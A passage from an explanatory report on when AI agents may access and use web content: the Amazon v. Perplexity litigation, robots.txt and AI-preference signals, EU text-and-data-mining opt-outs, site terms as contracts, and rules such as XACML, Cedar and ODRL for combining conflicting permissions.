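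Digital rights groups supported Perplexity out of concern for web access and research. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) argued on behalf of the foundation, the browser maker Mozilla and others that Amazon's reading of the law would let companies veto the tools people use to view public pages. They also disputed the security argument, pointing out that Comet stores a user's Amazon password on the user's device and never sends it to Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned separately that a company could make research into its own practices a crime just by sending the researchers a letter. Researchers often open test accounts to check, for example, whether a site shows different housing offers to people of different races.

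Amazon's point about identification is a good one, because a site owner can't permit or refuse an agent it can't recognise. The digital rights groups were mainly objecting to the penalty, and their argument is compatible with Amazon's. A site owner might be entitled to exclude an agent without being able to use a criminal hacking statute against anyone who ignores the exclusion.

### The injunction of March 2026

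On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court for the Northern District of California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. She found that the Assistant entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The order barred the agent from Amazon's site and, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected. The law firm WSGR notes that the judge thought the question was close.

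She relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Power's service brought together people's social media accounts, and Facebook users had given it access to theirs. Facebook objected by letter and put up technical blocks, but Power carried on. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. On that reasoning, a shopper's consent could not replace Amazon's.

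The injunction never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold while considering the appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported the hold on 17 March, the day the injunction was due to start.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On 4 August 2026 a panel of three judges threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization, because the panel concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. The argument has four steps:

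1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation.
2. To access a computer is to enter it, a definition the Supreme Court used in Van Buren v. United States (2021).
3. Only the browser on the user's machine exchanged data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions, which does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers.
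4. The Assistant can't be the one who enters either, since it is "a tool, not a person".

That leaves the user as the person who gained access. The California claim failed for the same reason. The state defines access more broadly, but liability under its statute still depends on which person gained access or caused it.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity access its site. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm to shoppers weak and abstract, and its security concerns unconvincing.

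The decision did not overrule Power Ventures. The panel observed that the earlier court had spent most of its analysis on authorization and had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The requirement for two permissions therefore still stands, but it applies only if the site owner first shows that the company behind the agent gained access.

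The panel also considered Meta v. BrandTotal, which involved a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant is more active, since it clicks and buys, but the judges thought BrandTotal was closer on the key question of whether the company's own servers contacted the site.

### What the decision left open

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it assessed only how likely Amazon was to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists other questions the judges did not reach, including whether Amazon had proved the $5,000 loss that a civil claim requires. The panel also left room for tort (civil wrong) claims and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

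The holding depends heavily on where the software runs. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that agents increasingly run on their providers' machines, citing OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. A provider's server would then contact the site directly. A shopper could give two agents the same instruction and unknowingly put one provider at much greater legal risk than the other.

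Wu proposes asking whose task the agent was performing. If the task was the user's, the provider would inherit the user's authorization, wherever the software ran. The provider would lose that protection if it used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for a product. This test is a better guide to responsibility than where the software ran, but a site owner can't see the user's instruction and may struggle to show that the agent departed from it. Wu answers that site owners can examine the requests their servers receive and get the remaining evidence in litigation.

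Amazon made a different argument against the decision when it asked for a rehearing before eleven judges. A user may tell the Assistant to "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then chooses Amazon, logs in with the stored credentials and completes the order. Amazon argues that this user never decided to enter the store. Under Wu's test, the agent is clearly still on the user's errand. The example is harder to reconcile with the panel's conclusion that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, because the user may not have known which shop the agent would visit.

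The Software & Information Industry Association supported the petition, saying the panel had created uncertainty about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider on 10 September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

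### Amazon turns to its terms

The case went back to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the court finds that the system works differently than the panel described, the question of access could reopen too.

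Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching the Conditions of Use, to which customers had agreed. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see people's passwords. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon could not use robots.txt to block Muse because the agent gave no name that a rule could address.

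The notice attributed the breach of contract to the customer. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy (2026), asks in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* where the August decision leaves users. If a court treats the user as the one who gains access, it may also treat the user as the one who broke the rules. Goldman notes that people can't research every site's terms before they visit, but also that Amazon had stated its objection clearly and it isn't obvious why the law should ignore it. So far the risk to shoppers seems mostly theoretical. Amazon's terms let it close the accounts of customers who use unauthorised agents, but Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had done so to anyone using the Assistant.

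### Whether robots.txt has legal force

In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had ignored Ziff Davis's robots.txt files and so violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Under the act, a measure controls access if a visitor needs something such as a password or a decryption process to get in, and a crawler needs nothing of the kind to fetch a page that robots.txt disallows.

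The ruling concerned circumvention, so it did not decide whether OpenAI was entitled to copy what it fetched. It also doesn't help an agent that bypasses a login or a paywall, because a court could well treat either as a control on access.

Courts have given machine-readable signals some weight as evidence of consent. In Field v. Google (2006), a federal court in Nevada held that an author had given Google an implied licence to keep cached copies of his pages because he knew how to tell Google not to and chose not to. But in Associated Press v. Meltwater (2013), a New York court refused to find that publishers had licensed a news-monitoring service to copy their articles by failing to block it in robots.txt. The Allow line at news.example is better evidence of consent than the lack of an instruction in those cases, since the site owner wrote it, but it is evidence only of the publisher's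 consent to a fetch.

### Terms as contracts

Site terms can support a claim where hacking law does not. The Ninth Circuit held in hiQ v. LinkedIn that collecting public data from a website is not access without authorization. But the lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The case ended in December 2022 with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

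A contract needs agreement, however. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), the Ninth Circuit held that a link to the terms at the foot of each page did not bind a customer who had no other notice of them. A user whose agent fetches one article from an unfamiliar site may therefore have no contract with that site. The user in the phone case can't easily make that argument, because a person who says "ignore the terms" evidently knows they exist.

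Terms also can't give a site owner rights over everything on the site. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, the social network, against Bright Data, a company that scrapes public web pages. X did not own its users' posts, and the judge held that it could not use its terms to create a private version of copyright over them. A publisher that used its terms to control copying of a freelance reviewer's work on its site could meet the same objection.

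### Opt-outs under European law

European Union law gives some signals a more direct effect. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content published online (Article 4(3)). After a valid reservation, a commercial miner needs permission. The reservation does not bind research organisations that mine for scientific research, because they have a separate exception.

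German courts have had to decide whether terms written in ordinary English count as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training, for downloading a photograph from an agency's website in 2021. The website's terms prohibited automated access, much like those at news.example. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that such wording might be enough, given what AI can now understand. On 10 December 2025 the appeal court held that it was not enough, because nobody had shown that software in 2021 could process such terms automatically.

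That reasoning is of little help to anyone who uses an agent today, because a language model can read a prohibition in plain English. If the agent has already recorded the clause, its user can hardly argue that the clause was unreadable. A court that applied the same test to a download made in 2026 might reach the opposite result.

The wording of a machine-readable rule also matters. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court held that news publishers had not shown a valid reservation of rights against HowardsHome, a media-monitoring company. The publishers' robots.txt files blocked several AI crawlers by name but did not mention HowardsHome.

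The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about formats. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. They also promise to respect other machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are technically workable and widely used by rightsholders. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation to decide which protocols belong on an agreed list.

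The code is voluntary and is meant for companies that develop general-purpose models. It doesn't bind the company in the phone case, which only uses such a model. It's also unclear whether the directive's opt-out covers the phone summary, because lawyers disagree about whether an AI system that reads and summarises one article is doing text and data mining. An agent shouldn't treat every opt-out from training as a legal prohibition on reading.

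### Objections to giving signals more force

Brewster Kahle of the Internet Archive described the Library of Congress's stray crawler rule because he wants the IETF to prevent robots.txt entries from becoming legally binding. If they were, an archive could break the law by copying public-domain material against a rule that nobody in charge had chosen.

The European rule avoids part of this problem because only a rightsholder can reserve rights, so nobody can reserve them in a work that is out of copyright. The rule is less helpful for content that someone owns, because a court would still have to decide whether a platform's default opt-out counts as the owner's reservation.

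Rightsholders can reply to Kahle that if no signal they send has legal force, they can protect their work only by putting it behind a login, which would close more of the web than a bad robots.txt entry does. A narrower rule might satisfy both sides if it gave legal force only to signals whose author had the authority to send them and meant them to apply to the use in question. Current files rarely contain enough information to prove either the author's authority or their intent.

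### When an agreement overrides a published preference

Keller and Thomson say in the AI Preferences vocabulary draft that a specific agreement likely overrides a general preference. A site owner who writes `ai-use=n` in robots.txt is addressing everyone. If the owner then signs a contract that allows one company to make AI summaries, the contract is better evidence of what the owner wants from that company, and it binds both parties.

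By the same principle, a contract that forbids AI summaries would override the `ai-use=y` header on the phone review, though anyone not bound by the contract could still rely on the header.

The agreement overrides the prohibition only between the parties to it, and only on matters they have the power to decide. If the publisher set `ai-use=n` at the reviewer's request, because the reviewer kept the copyright, a subscription contract with the publisher can't withdraw the reviewer's objection. The override is also only likely because a contract that doesn't mention AI overrides nothing, and an agent that sees only the word "subscriber" in its instructions doesn't know what the contract contains.

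### Not unlawful and permitted

In the August decision, the panel found only that one company, Perplexity, had probably not violated two hacking statutes. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out and continued to object after losing. The ruling therefore supports at most a weak permission to shop on Amazon, which an agent could easily mistake for a strong one from the site owner.

An act can also be unlawful even when someone has permitted it. The publisher of news.example might give the company permission to reproduce the whole review when the reviewer owns the copyright. The copying could still infringe the reviewer's rights, even if the publisher gave permission in good faith.

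In other cases nobody's permission is necessary. The report may state the phone's battery life even if the publisher would prefer it didn't. American law also allows fair use, which can cover limited quotation in a review or commentary, and the CC BY-NC licence leaves such exceptions intact. An agent therefore needs to record what the law appears to allow separately from what each party has said. If it records both simply as "allowed", it may tell its user that a site owner has consented to something the owner has asked people not to do.

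### What the subscription could authorise

The user's reason for ignoring the terms at news.example was that the company subscribes. This could be a good reason, depending on the agreement, but a right to read the site does not obviously include a right to read it with an agent.

Oracle v. Rimini Street (2018) helps to separate breach of contract from violation of computer access law. Rimini, a software support company, used automated tools to download Oracle's support files for customers who had licences to them. Oracle's terms prohibited the method. The Ninth Circuit held that taking files by a prohibited method does not violate California's computer access statute if the taking itself is generally permitted. A company with a valid subscription could make a similar argument if the publisher accused it of hacking, but it might still have broken the contract.

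Whether the user or the provider gains access matters less here than it did for Perplexity. The company deploys the agent and employs the user, so it is answerable for the fetch either way. The distinction would matter again if a separate provider ran the agent's browser on its own servers, because the publisher's consent might cover the company's staff and software but not an outside firm.

| What the agent wants to do | What the subscription could settle |
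|---|---|
| Fetch the review automatically | It could contain the written consent that the terms require, perhaps with limits on volume or on who may use the account |
| Give the review to a language model | It could replace the publisher's own `ai-use` preferences, but not an objection from a reviewer who kept the rights |
| Reproduce the reviewer's wording in a paid report | It could permit this only if the publisher owns the copyright or holds a licence that it can pass on |
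| State the phone's battery life | The company needs no copyright permission for this |
| Depart from "Follow robots.txt" | Nothing, because the instruction came from the operator |

The rightsholder can still sell a separate commercial licence for a text released under CC BY-NC, and a subscription could include that licence if the publisher has the necessary rights. Corporate subscriptions sometimes include rights to copy or circulate articles, but ordinary readers' subscriptions seldom do.

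If the company has only an ordinary subscription, the user's argument may work against the company. People usually accept a site's terms when they subscribe, so the subscription would then prove that the company had agreed to the clause against automated access. Unlike a stranger who followed a link to the review, a subscriber who clicked "I agree" could not say that they never saw the terms.

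## Combining several answers into one

An agent may know whose permission it needs and still find conflicting answers. The publisher of news.example disallows AI use in robots.txt but allows it in the HTTP header of the phone review. In *Priority conflict between HTTP Header and Robots.txt in draft-ietf-aipref-attach*, a February post to the IETF's mailing list, happypants (2026) raised almost the same case, asking which instruction a crawler should follow if the header allows training and robots.txt disallows it.

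The agent needs a combining rule, a fixed rule that turns several answers into one. Companies needed such rules for their own computer systems long before anyone wrote them for web content, because the IT, legal and finance departments may all have policies on the same records. The policy languages companies use offer several combining rules, which give different results for the phone review.

### The XACML rules

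XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) is a standard from the industry consortium OASIS. An XACML rule returns Permit or Deny if it applies to the request, NotApplicable if it does not, and Indeterminate if an error prevents the software from evaluating it. The software also records what a failed rule could have returned: Indeterminate{D} for Deny but not Permit, Indeterminate{P} for Permit but not Deny, and Indeterminate{DP} for either.

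Under deny-overrides, any single prohibition decides the matter. The software works down this list and stops at the first line that fits:

```
1. any Deny                                          → Deny
2. any Indeterminate{DP}                             → Indeterminate{DP}
3. Indeterminate{D}, and a Permit or Indeterminate{P} → Indeterminate{DP}
4. any Indeterminate{D}                              → Indeterminate{D}
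5. any Permit                                        → Permit
6. any Indeterminate{P}                              → Indeterminate{P}
7. otherwise                                         → NotApplicable
```

Under the lines about errors, an error affects the result only if the missing answer could have changed it. When one rule permits a request and another returns an error, the result is Permit if the second rule could not have prohibited the request, and Indeterminate if it could have.

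Permit-overrides is the same procedure with Permit and Deny exchanged, so any single permission decides the matter.

First-applicable depends on the order in which the administrator listed the rules:

```
for each rule, in the listed order:
    Permit or Deny   → return that answer
    Indeterminate    → return Indeterminate
    NotApplicable    → go to the next rule
no rules left        → NotApplicable
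```

Only-one-applicable combines whole policies, not the rules inside them. If exactly one policy covers the request, its answer is the result. If two or more cover it, the result is Indeterminate, even if they all permit the request. This suits an administrator who has made each department responsible for different requests and wants to know when two departments' policies cover the same one.

The last two rules always return Permit or Deny because they supply a default. Their names are misleading because each starts with the default, while the other answer wins any conflict. Deny-unless-permit has a strict default, but one Permit outweighs any number of Denies. Permit-unless-deny has a lenient default, but one Deny outweighs any number of Permits. OASIS recommends using these rules at the top level of a set of policies, where the software must give a definite answer.

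| XACML rule | If nothing applies | If a rule fails with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | NotApplicable | Indeterminate, if the missing answer could have changed the result |
| Permit-overrides | NotApplicable | Indeterminate, if the missing answer could have changed the result |
| First-applicable | NotApplicable | Indeterminate, unless an earlier rule has already answered |
| Only-one-applicable | NotApplicable | Indeterminate |
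| Deny-unless-permit | Deny | the software ignores the error |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | the software ignores the error |

The bottom row is the dangerous one for an agent. If the agent's request for a site's terms times out, permit-unless-deny treats the terms as if they contained no prohibition.

OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, still includes all of these rules, though it may package them differently for whole policies. It also lets users define their own rules.

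### Cedar, ODRL and AI Preferences

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It has one combining rule, which administrators cannot change:

```
Allow   if at least one permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is
Deny    otherwise
```

In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the policy language's design denies every request that satisfies a forbid policy and every request that satisfies no permit policy. The order of the policies does not affect the decision.

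Cedar's decisions look like deny-overrides with a strict default, but Cedar handles errors differently. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that when a policy causes an error, the engine leaves it out of the decision, which Cedar's documentation calls "skip-on-error". If a forbid policy causes an error and a permit policy applies, Cedar allows the request, where XACML's deny-overrides would return Indeterminate. The engine reports which policies failed, and a validator can catch most of these errors before the policies are used. This works when an administrator can correct the policies in advance, but an agent has to take files written by strangers as they are.

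The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for expressing licences and similar policies. The *ODRL Information Model 2.2* lets the writer of each policy choose what happens when a permission and a prohibition conflict. The permission wins under `perm`, and the prohibition wins under `prohibit`. Under `invalid`, the default, a conflict makes the whole policy void. If software merges policies with different settings and their rules conflict, the result is also void.

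W3C illustrates this with two policies that different owners set for the same file. One owner permits any use. The other permits display but prohibits printing, which is a kind of use. If both owners choose `perm`, people may print the file. If the first chooses `perm` and the second chooses `prohibit`, the merged policy is void, and people lose permission to display the file even though both owners allowed it. In an earlier draft, W3C (2016) noted that it still had to clarify what happens when one policy has `perm` and the other `prohibit`, and it later decided to void both.

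The AI Preferences rule, which Keller and Thomson offer for cases where the recipient has no other way to resolve a conflict, has three steps for each category of use:

1. If any statement disallows the use, the result is disallow.
2. Otherwise, if any statement allows it, the result is allow.
3. Otherwise, the result is unknown.

This rule is deny-overrides without the lines for errors. A statement that software cannot parse counts as unknown, so it does not affect the result. The rule applies only between statements. Within a statement, the last value for a category replaces earlier ones, so `ai-use=n, ai-use=y` in one header means allow, while the same two values in separate statements mean disallow. A site owner who adds a new preference to the end of an old header may not realise that the old one no longer applies.

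### A truth table for two sources

The table shows what each rule returns when two sources answer the same question. A stands for allow, D for disallow, a dash for no answer and E for an error.

| Sources 1 and 2 | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Only-one-applicable | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny | Cedar | ODRL default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | A | A | A | E | A | A | A | A |
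| A, D | D | A | A | E | A | D | D | void |
| D, A | D | A | D | E | A | D | D | void |
| D, D | D | D | D | E | D | D | D | D |
| A, – | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| D, – | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| –, – | – | – | – | – | D | A | D | – |

The AI Preferences rule gives the same results as the deny-overrides column, with "unknown" in place of the dash. ODRL's `prohibit` and `perm` settings match the deny-overrides and permit-overrides columns, respectively.

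When only one source answers, every rule returns that answer. Only-one-applicable differs from the other rules by rejecting two answers that agree. Otherwise, the rules differ only when the sources contradict each other or when neither has answered.

### Why "both" and "neither" need different handling

It is tempting to treat contradiction and silence alike, since neither gives the agent a clear answer. The logician Nuel Belnap worked out how to keep them apart in *How a computer should think* (1977). The computer he had in mind takes facts from several informants. *Multiple-valued Logics* describes them as generally reliable but sometimes wrong on a particular point, so the computer may hear that something is true and later that it is false. Belnap gave it four values, which amount to the set of answers it has heard so far:

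```
allow       {allow}
disallow    {disallow}
both        {allow, disallow}
neither     { }
```

The computer pools two sources by taking the union of their sets. Pooling an allow with silence gives allow, and pooling an allow with a disallow gives both.

*Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017) describes two ways to order these values. One runs from least to most permissive, with "disallow" at the bottom, "allow" at the top, and "both" and "neither" in between, unranked relative to each other. The other runs from least to most information, with "neither" at the bottom and "both" at the top.

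An agent can use the second ordering to decide what to do next. If it has heard nothing, it should keep looking, because another source may supply the answer. If it has heard both answers, more sources can't resolve the conflict, because taking a union never removes an answer. The agent has to discount one of the answers, rank the people who gave them or ask somebody.

A rule that always returns allow or disallow must therefore make two choices, one for each of these values. That leaves four possible rules:

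| | "Neither" becomes disallow | "Neither" becomes allow |
|---|---|---|
| "Both" becomes disallow | Cedar | permit-unless-deny |
| "Both" becomes allow | deny-unless-permit | permit-overrides, with allow as the default |

Cedar returns Deny both when no policy permits a request and when a policy forbids it, even if another permits it. Cedar's guide to writing policies calls the first case an implicit deny and the second an explicit deny. An agent should tell its user which one occurred, because a user who learns that nobody has given permission can go and ask for it, while one who learns that the publisher has refused knows that someone would have to change their mind.

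The order of the steps matters too. Bruns and Huth, in *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, describe a city that wants to merge the policies of its two libraries. One library lets the public use its coatroom. The other has no coatroom, so its policy does not mention one. If each library first replaces silence with "deny", the city receives one grant and one denial. It sees a conflict, resolves it cautiously and closes the coatroom. If the city pools the policies first and applies the default afterwards, it gets the sensible answer:

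```
default first:   allow, disallow  →  both   →  disallow
pool first:      allow, neither   →  allow
```

An agent that checks six kinds of signal could easily repeat the city's mistake by recording every missing file as a refusal. Most sites use only a few of these signals, so one explicit permission would not be enough.

Errors don't fit any of the four values. As *The Logic of XACML* (2011) points out, Belnap's logic has no counterpart to Indeterminate, and "both" is a poor substitute. A timeout while loading the terms shows neither that two people disagree nor that the publisher is silent. RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, usefully distinguishes a missing file from an error. If the server responds that the file does not exist, a crawler may fetch anything, but if the server fails to respond properly, the crawler must assume that the whole site is closed.

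### AI use at news.example

Suppose the AI Preferences working group decides that `ai-use` covers pages a user names by URL, so that both the `n` in robots.txt and the `y` in the phone review's header apply. The rules then give these answers to whether the agent may give the review to a language model:

| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | disallow |
| Permit-overrides | allow |
| First-applicable | disallow if robots.txt comes first, allow if the header does |
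| Only-one-applicable | error |
| Deny-unless-permit | allow |
| Permit-unless-deny | disallow |
| Cedar | disallow |
| ODRL, both set to `perm` | allow |
| ODRL, both set to `prohibit` | disallow |
| ODRL, default or different settings | void |
| AI Preferences | disallow |

First-applicable is a poor choice here because nobody at news.example put the two statements in order. A crawler normally reads robots.txt before it requests a page, so if it stopped at the first answer, it would get "disallow" only because it read that file first.

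A void result doesn't help the agent either, because it removes both the permission and the prohibition and leaves the agent with whatever default it uses when no rule applies. If that default is to allow the action, a publisher who prohibited it in one place and permitted it in another ends up worse off than one who only prohibited it.

The AI Preferences rule naturally applies here, since both statements use its vocabulary, and it gives disallow. But a capitalization error could reverse that result. If the administrator had typed `AI-Use=n` in robots.txt, the parser would reject the line, the objection would become unknown, and the header's permission would apply. An agent that treated the bad line as an XACML error under deny-overrides would get Indeterminate, which would alert it to the problem. An agent that uses a language model can also infer what the administrator probably meant.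 It would be reasonable for the agent to record that guess and check it instead of treating the error as permission.

### The case for deny-overrides

Cedar and the AI Preferences draft both use deny-overrides or something close to it. Supporters of the rule can cite three advantages, some stronger than others.

Under deny-overrides, the result doesn't depend on the order in which the agent reads the sources. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* says this makes policies easier to understand because a reader can consider them one at a time. Order independence is a good reason to reject first-applicable, but not to prefer deny-overrides to permit-overrides, which is also independent of order.

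Deny-overrides is also safer when sources are missing, but only if the agent has already found a valid prohibition. Nothing it reads later can change that answer, so it can stop without reading everything. A prohibition in an unread source could still override a permission, though. An agent that reads the Allow line at news.example but fails to load the terms will conclude that it may fetch the review, and deny-overrides doesn't prevent this. To guard against this error, the agent needs a list of the sources it expected to read and has to treat a failure to load one as a possible prohibition, as XACML does.

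The most important advantage is that each party keeps a veto. If an act needs permission from both the publisher and the reviewer, either should be able to refuse. Permit-overrides would let the publisher give away the reviewer's rights. Some people also read European rules on AI training this way. In the chat log of a September 2025 meeting of the AI Preferences group (IETF, 2025), Erin Simon argued that under the EU's code of practice an opt-out through either robots.txt or another recognised format is binding, but Kevin Kelley read the code differently.

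Deny-overrides gives a veto to everyone whose statement reaches the agent, including people with no authority over the act. A hosting company's default setting counts as much as an author's deliberate refusal. The usual objection to the rule is that it can also let a general prohibition defeat a more specific permission.

### What the veto costs

Every extra source is another chance for a mistaken prohibition. Suppose an agent consults six sources about an act that is in fact permitted, and each source wrongly prohibits it 5% of the time, independently of the others. Under deny-overrides the agent goes ahead only if all six are right:

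```
chance that all six are right        0.95^6      ≈ 0.74
chance that the agent is blocked     1 − 0.95^6  ≈ 0.26
```

If an agent refuses an act whenever any source prohibits it, sources that are each 95% accurate and err independently would together block about 10% of permitted acts with two sources, 26% with six and 40% with ten.

Permit-overrides has the same weakness in reverse. If the act is in fact prohibited and each source wrongly permits it 5% of the time, a single mistake is enough to let the agent through:

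| | Permitted act blocked | Prohibited act allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | 26% | 1 in 64 million |
| Permit-overrides | 1 in 64 million | 26% |

The figure of 1 in 64 million is 0.05^6, the chance that all six sources are wrong together.

No real website will match these numbers. Most sources have no rule about most acts, so they have fewer chances to be wrong. Their errors are also rarely independent. If one platform template produces a site's robots.txt rules, headers and licence tags, they will tend to be wrong together. With perfectly correlated errors, six sources would block 5% of permitted acts, the same as one source, and the 1 in 64 million figure would also rise to 5%.

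Which rule does less harm depends on how often agents attempt prohibited acts and how bad each kind of mistake is. In the six-source example, if 90% of the acts an agent attempts are permitted, deny-overrides makes nine times as many mistakes as permit-overrides. Deny-overrides is still the better rule if a wrongful act does more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That seems plausible for an agent that buys things or publishes other people's text, but much less plausible for one that reads a public review and reports the product's battery life.

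A majority vote, which Bruns and Huth show can be expressed with Belnap's operators, would keep both kinds of mistake fairly rare. If three independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time, whether the act is permitted or prohibited. Under the same conditions, deny-overrides would block 14% of permitted acts but let through only 1 in 8,000 prohibited acts. Voting treats the sources as evidence of a single fact, which makes sense if three files all indicate what one publisher wants. It doesn't make sense if the sources are three people who each have the right to refuse, because two of them can't outvote the third on how that person's property is used.

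### Defaults for silence

The default, meaning how an agent treats silence, often affects more sites than the choice of combining rule. Based on Zyte's figures for popular sites, an AI crawler that read only robots.txt would be allowed to enter about 60% of them if it treated silence as permission, and fewer than 2% if it treated silence as refusal. Choosing between deny-overrides and permit-overrides would make no difference to this crawler, because it reads only one source.

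Keller and Thomson take no position on the default for an unknown preference. At the September 2025 meeting, Max Gendler worried that leaving it open favours the companies that use content. He argued that if the vocabulary has only a few categories, whatever it leaves out is permitted by default. Kelley asked whether that was worse than the existing situation, in which site owners had no such vocabulary. Gendler thought it was better in some ways and worse in others.

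His worry applies to any short list of categories. Adding more categories would help site owners who have particular objections, but someone will always find a use that the list doesn't cover, and the default will apply to it.

A strict default works best when the person who sets it can also write the permissions. *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that AWS's service for running AI agents, which uses Cedar, refuses every action unless a policy explicitly permits it. A company that deploys an agent knows which tools the agent has and can write a policy for each. But it can't write permissions on behalf of every site the agent might visit, and most site owners haven't written any, so an agent with a strict default for reading public pages would be close to useless.

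So a single default is unlikely to work for every action. An agent could follow RFC 9309's permissive default for crawling and copyright law's strict default for copying, and use a strict default for actions that are hard to undo, such as placing an order. Neither the draft nor the law settles the default for AI use, so the operator has to choose one. The agent should record this as the operator's choice, not as the site owner's permission.

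### Parties who share no authority

Someone has to choose the combining rule. Inside a company, this is rarely controversial, because the departments that write the policies all answer to the same management. In AWS's example for Cedar, Jane, a user of a photo-sharing service, accidentally gives a friend permission to see a private photo of a receipt. The service's general policy against showing private photos to other people overrides her permission. This is reasonable because the service runs the system and Jane agreed to its terms.

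No one manages the publisher, the reviewer and the company in the phone case together, so the rule is chosen by whoever configures the company's agent, who has an interest in the result. ODRL avoids this by letting each owner choose a setting, but the policy is void if two owners choose differently, so the scheme fails when owners disagree about who should win.

OASIS's ACAL draft mentions parties with separate interests. In its example, a company and the person whose data it holds each set some of the rules for disclosing that data, and software must combine them. The draft leaves the choice of combining rule to whoever configures the software. Tsankov et al. (2014) noted that existing languages could describe either how one party delegates authority to another or how to combine policies, but not both. They designed BelLog, a language built on Belnap's four values, to do both. An agent could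 use something like it, but only if the signals identified who had authority over what, and web signals rarely do.

Even without that information, it helps to separate two operations that deny-overrides runs together. Pooling collects several statements of one party's decision. The other operation, which Bruns and Huth write as a logical "and", applies when an act needs consent from two parties. It returns allow only if both allow, and disallow if either disallows. The results differ where the parties disagree or where one of them is silent:

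| First answer | Second answer | Pooled, as statements of one decision | Combined, as two required consents |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow | allow | allow | allow |
| allow | disallow | both | disallow |
| allow | silence | allow | neither |
| disallow | silence | disallow | disallow |

If two parties must both consent, a refusal by either one settles the matter, so a yes and a no don't conflict. Silence also counts as a lack of consent. A city setting a policy on coatrooms can ignore the silence of a library that has none, but a reviewer who owns the copyright and has said nothing about reproducing the text has not consented, even if the publisher clearly has. Deny-overrides would return allow in that case because it checks only for denials.

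The two `ai-use` statements at news.example could fit either pattern:

- If the publisher wrote both, they are inconsistent statements of one party's decision. The agent should pool them, which gives "both", and the AI Preferences rule then turns this into disallow.
- If the publisher set `y` for itself and `n` at the reviewer's request, and the use needs the reviewer's permission, the reviewer has refused. The answer is disallow, without any need for a rule about conflicts.
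- If the reviewer asked for `y` and the `n` is a hosting company's default that the publisher never chose, the `n` may express no decision by anyone with power over the use. The answer could then be allow.

The files don't show which of these is true. Disallow is the right answer in the first two cases, and the third depends on facts the agent would have to find out, so the agent should start from disallow and look for evidence that the prohibition doesn't count.

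## Letting specific rules and exceptions prevail

A publisher who prohibits a use across a whole site and then allows it on one page usually means that page to be an exception. Deny-overrides treats the exception as a contradiction and applies the prohibition. At news.example, the site-wide `ai-use=n` in robots.txt overrides the `ai-use=y` header on the phone review, even if someone set that header specifically to exempt the review.

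### The argument on the IETF's mailing list

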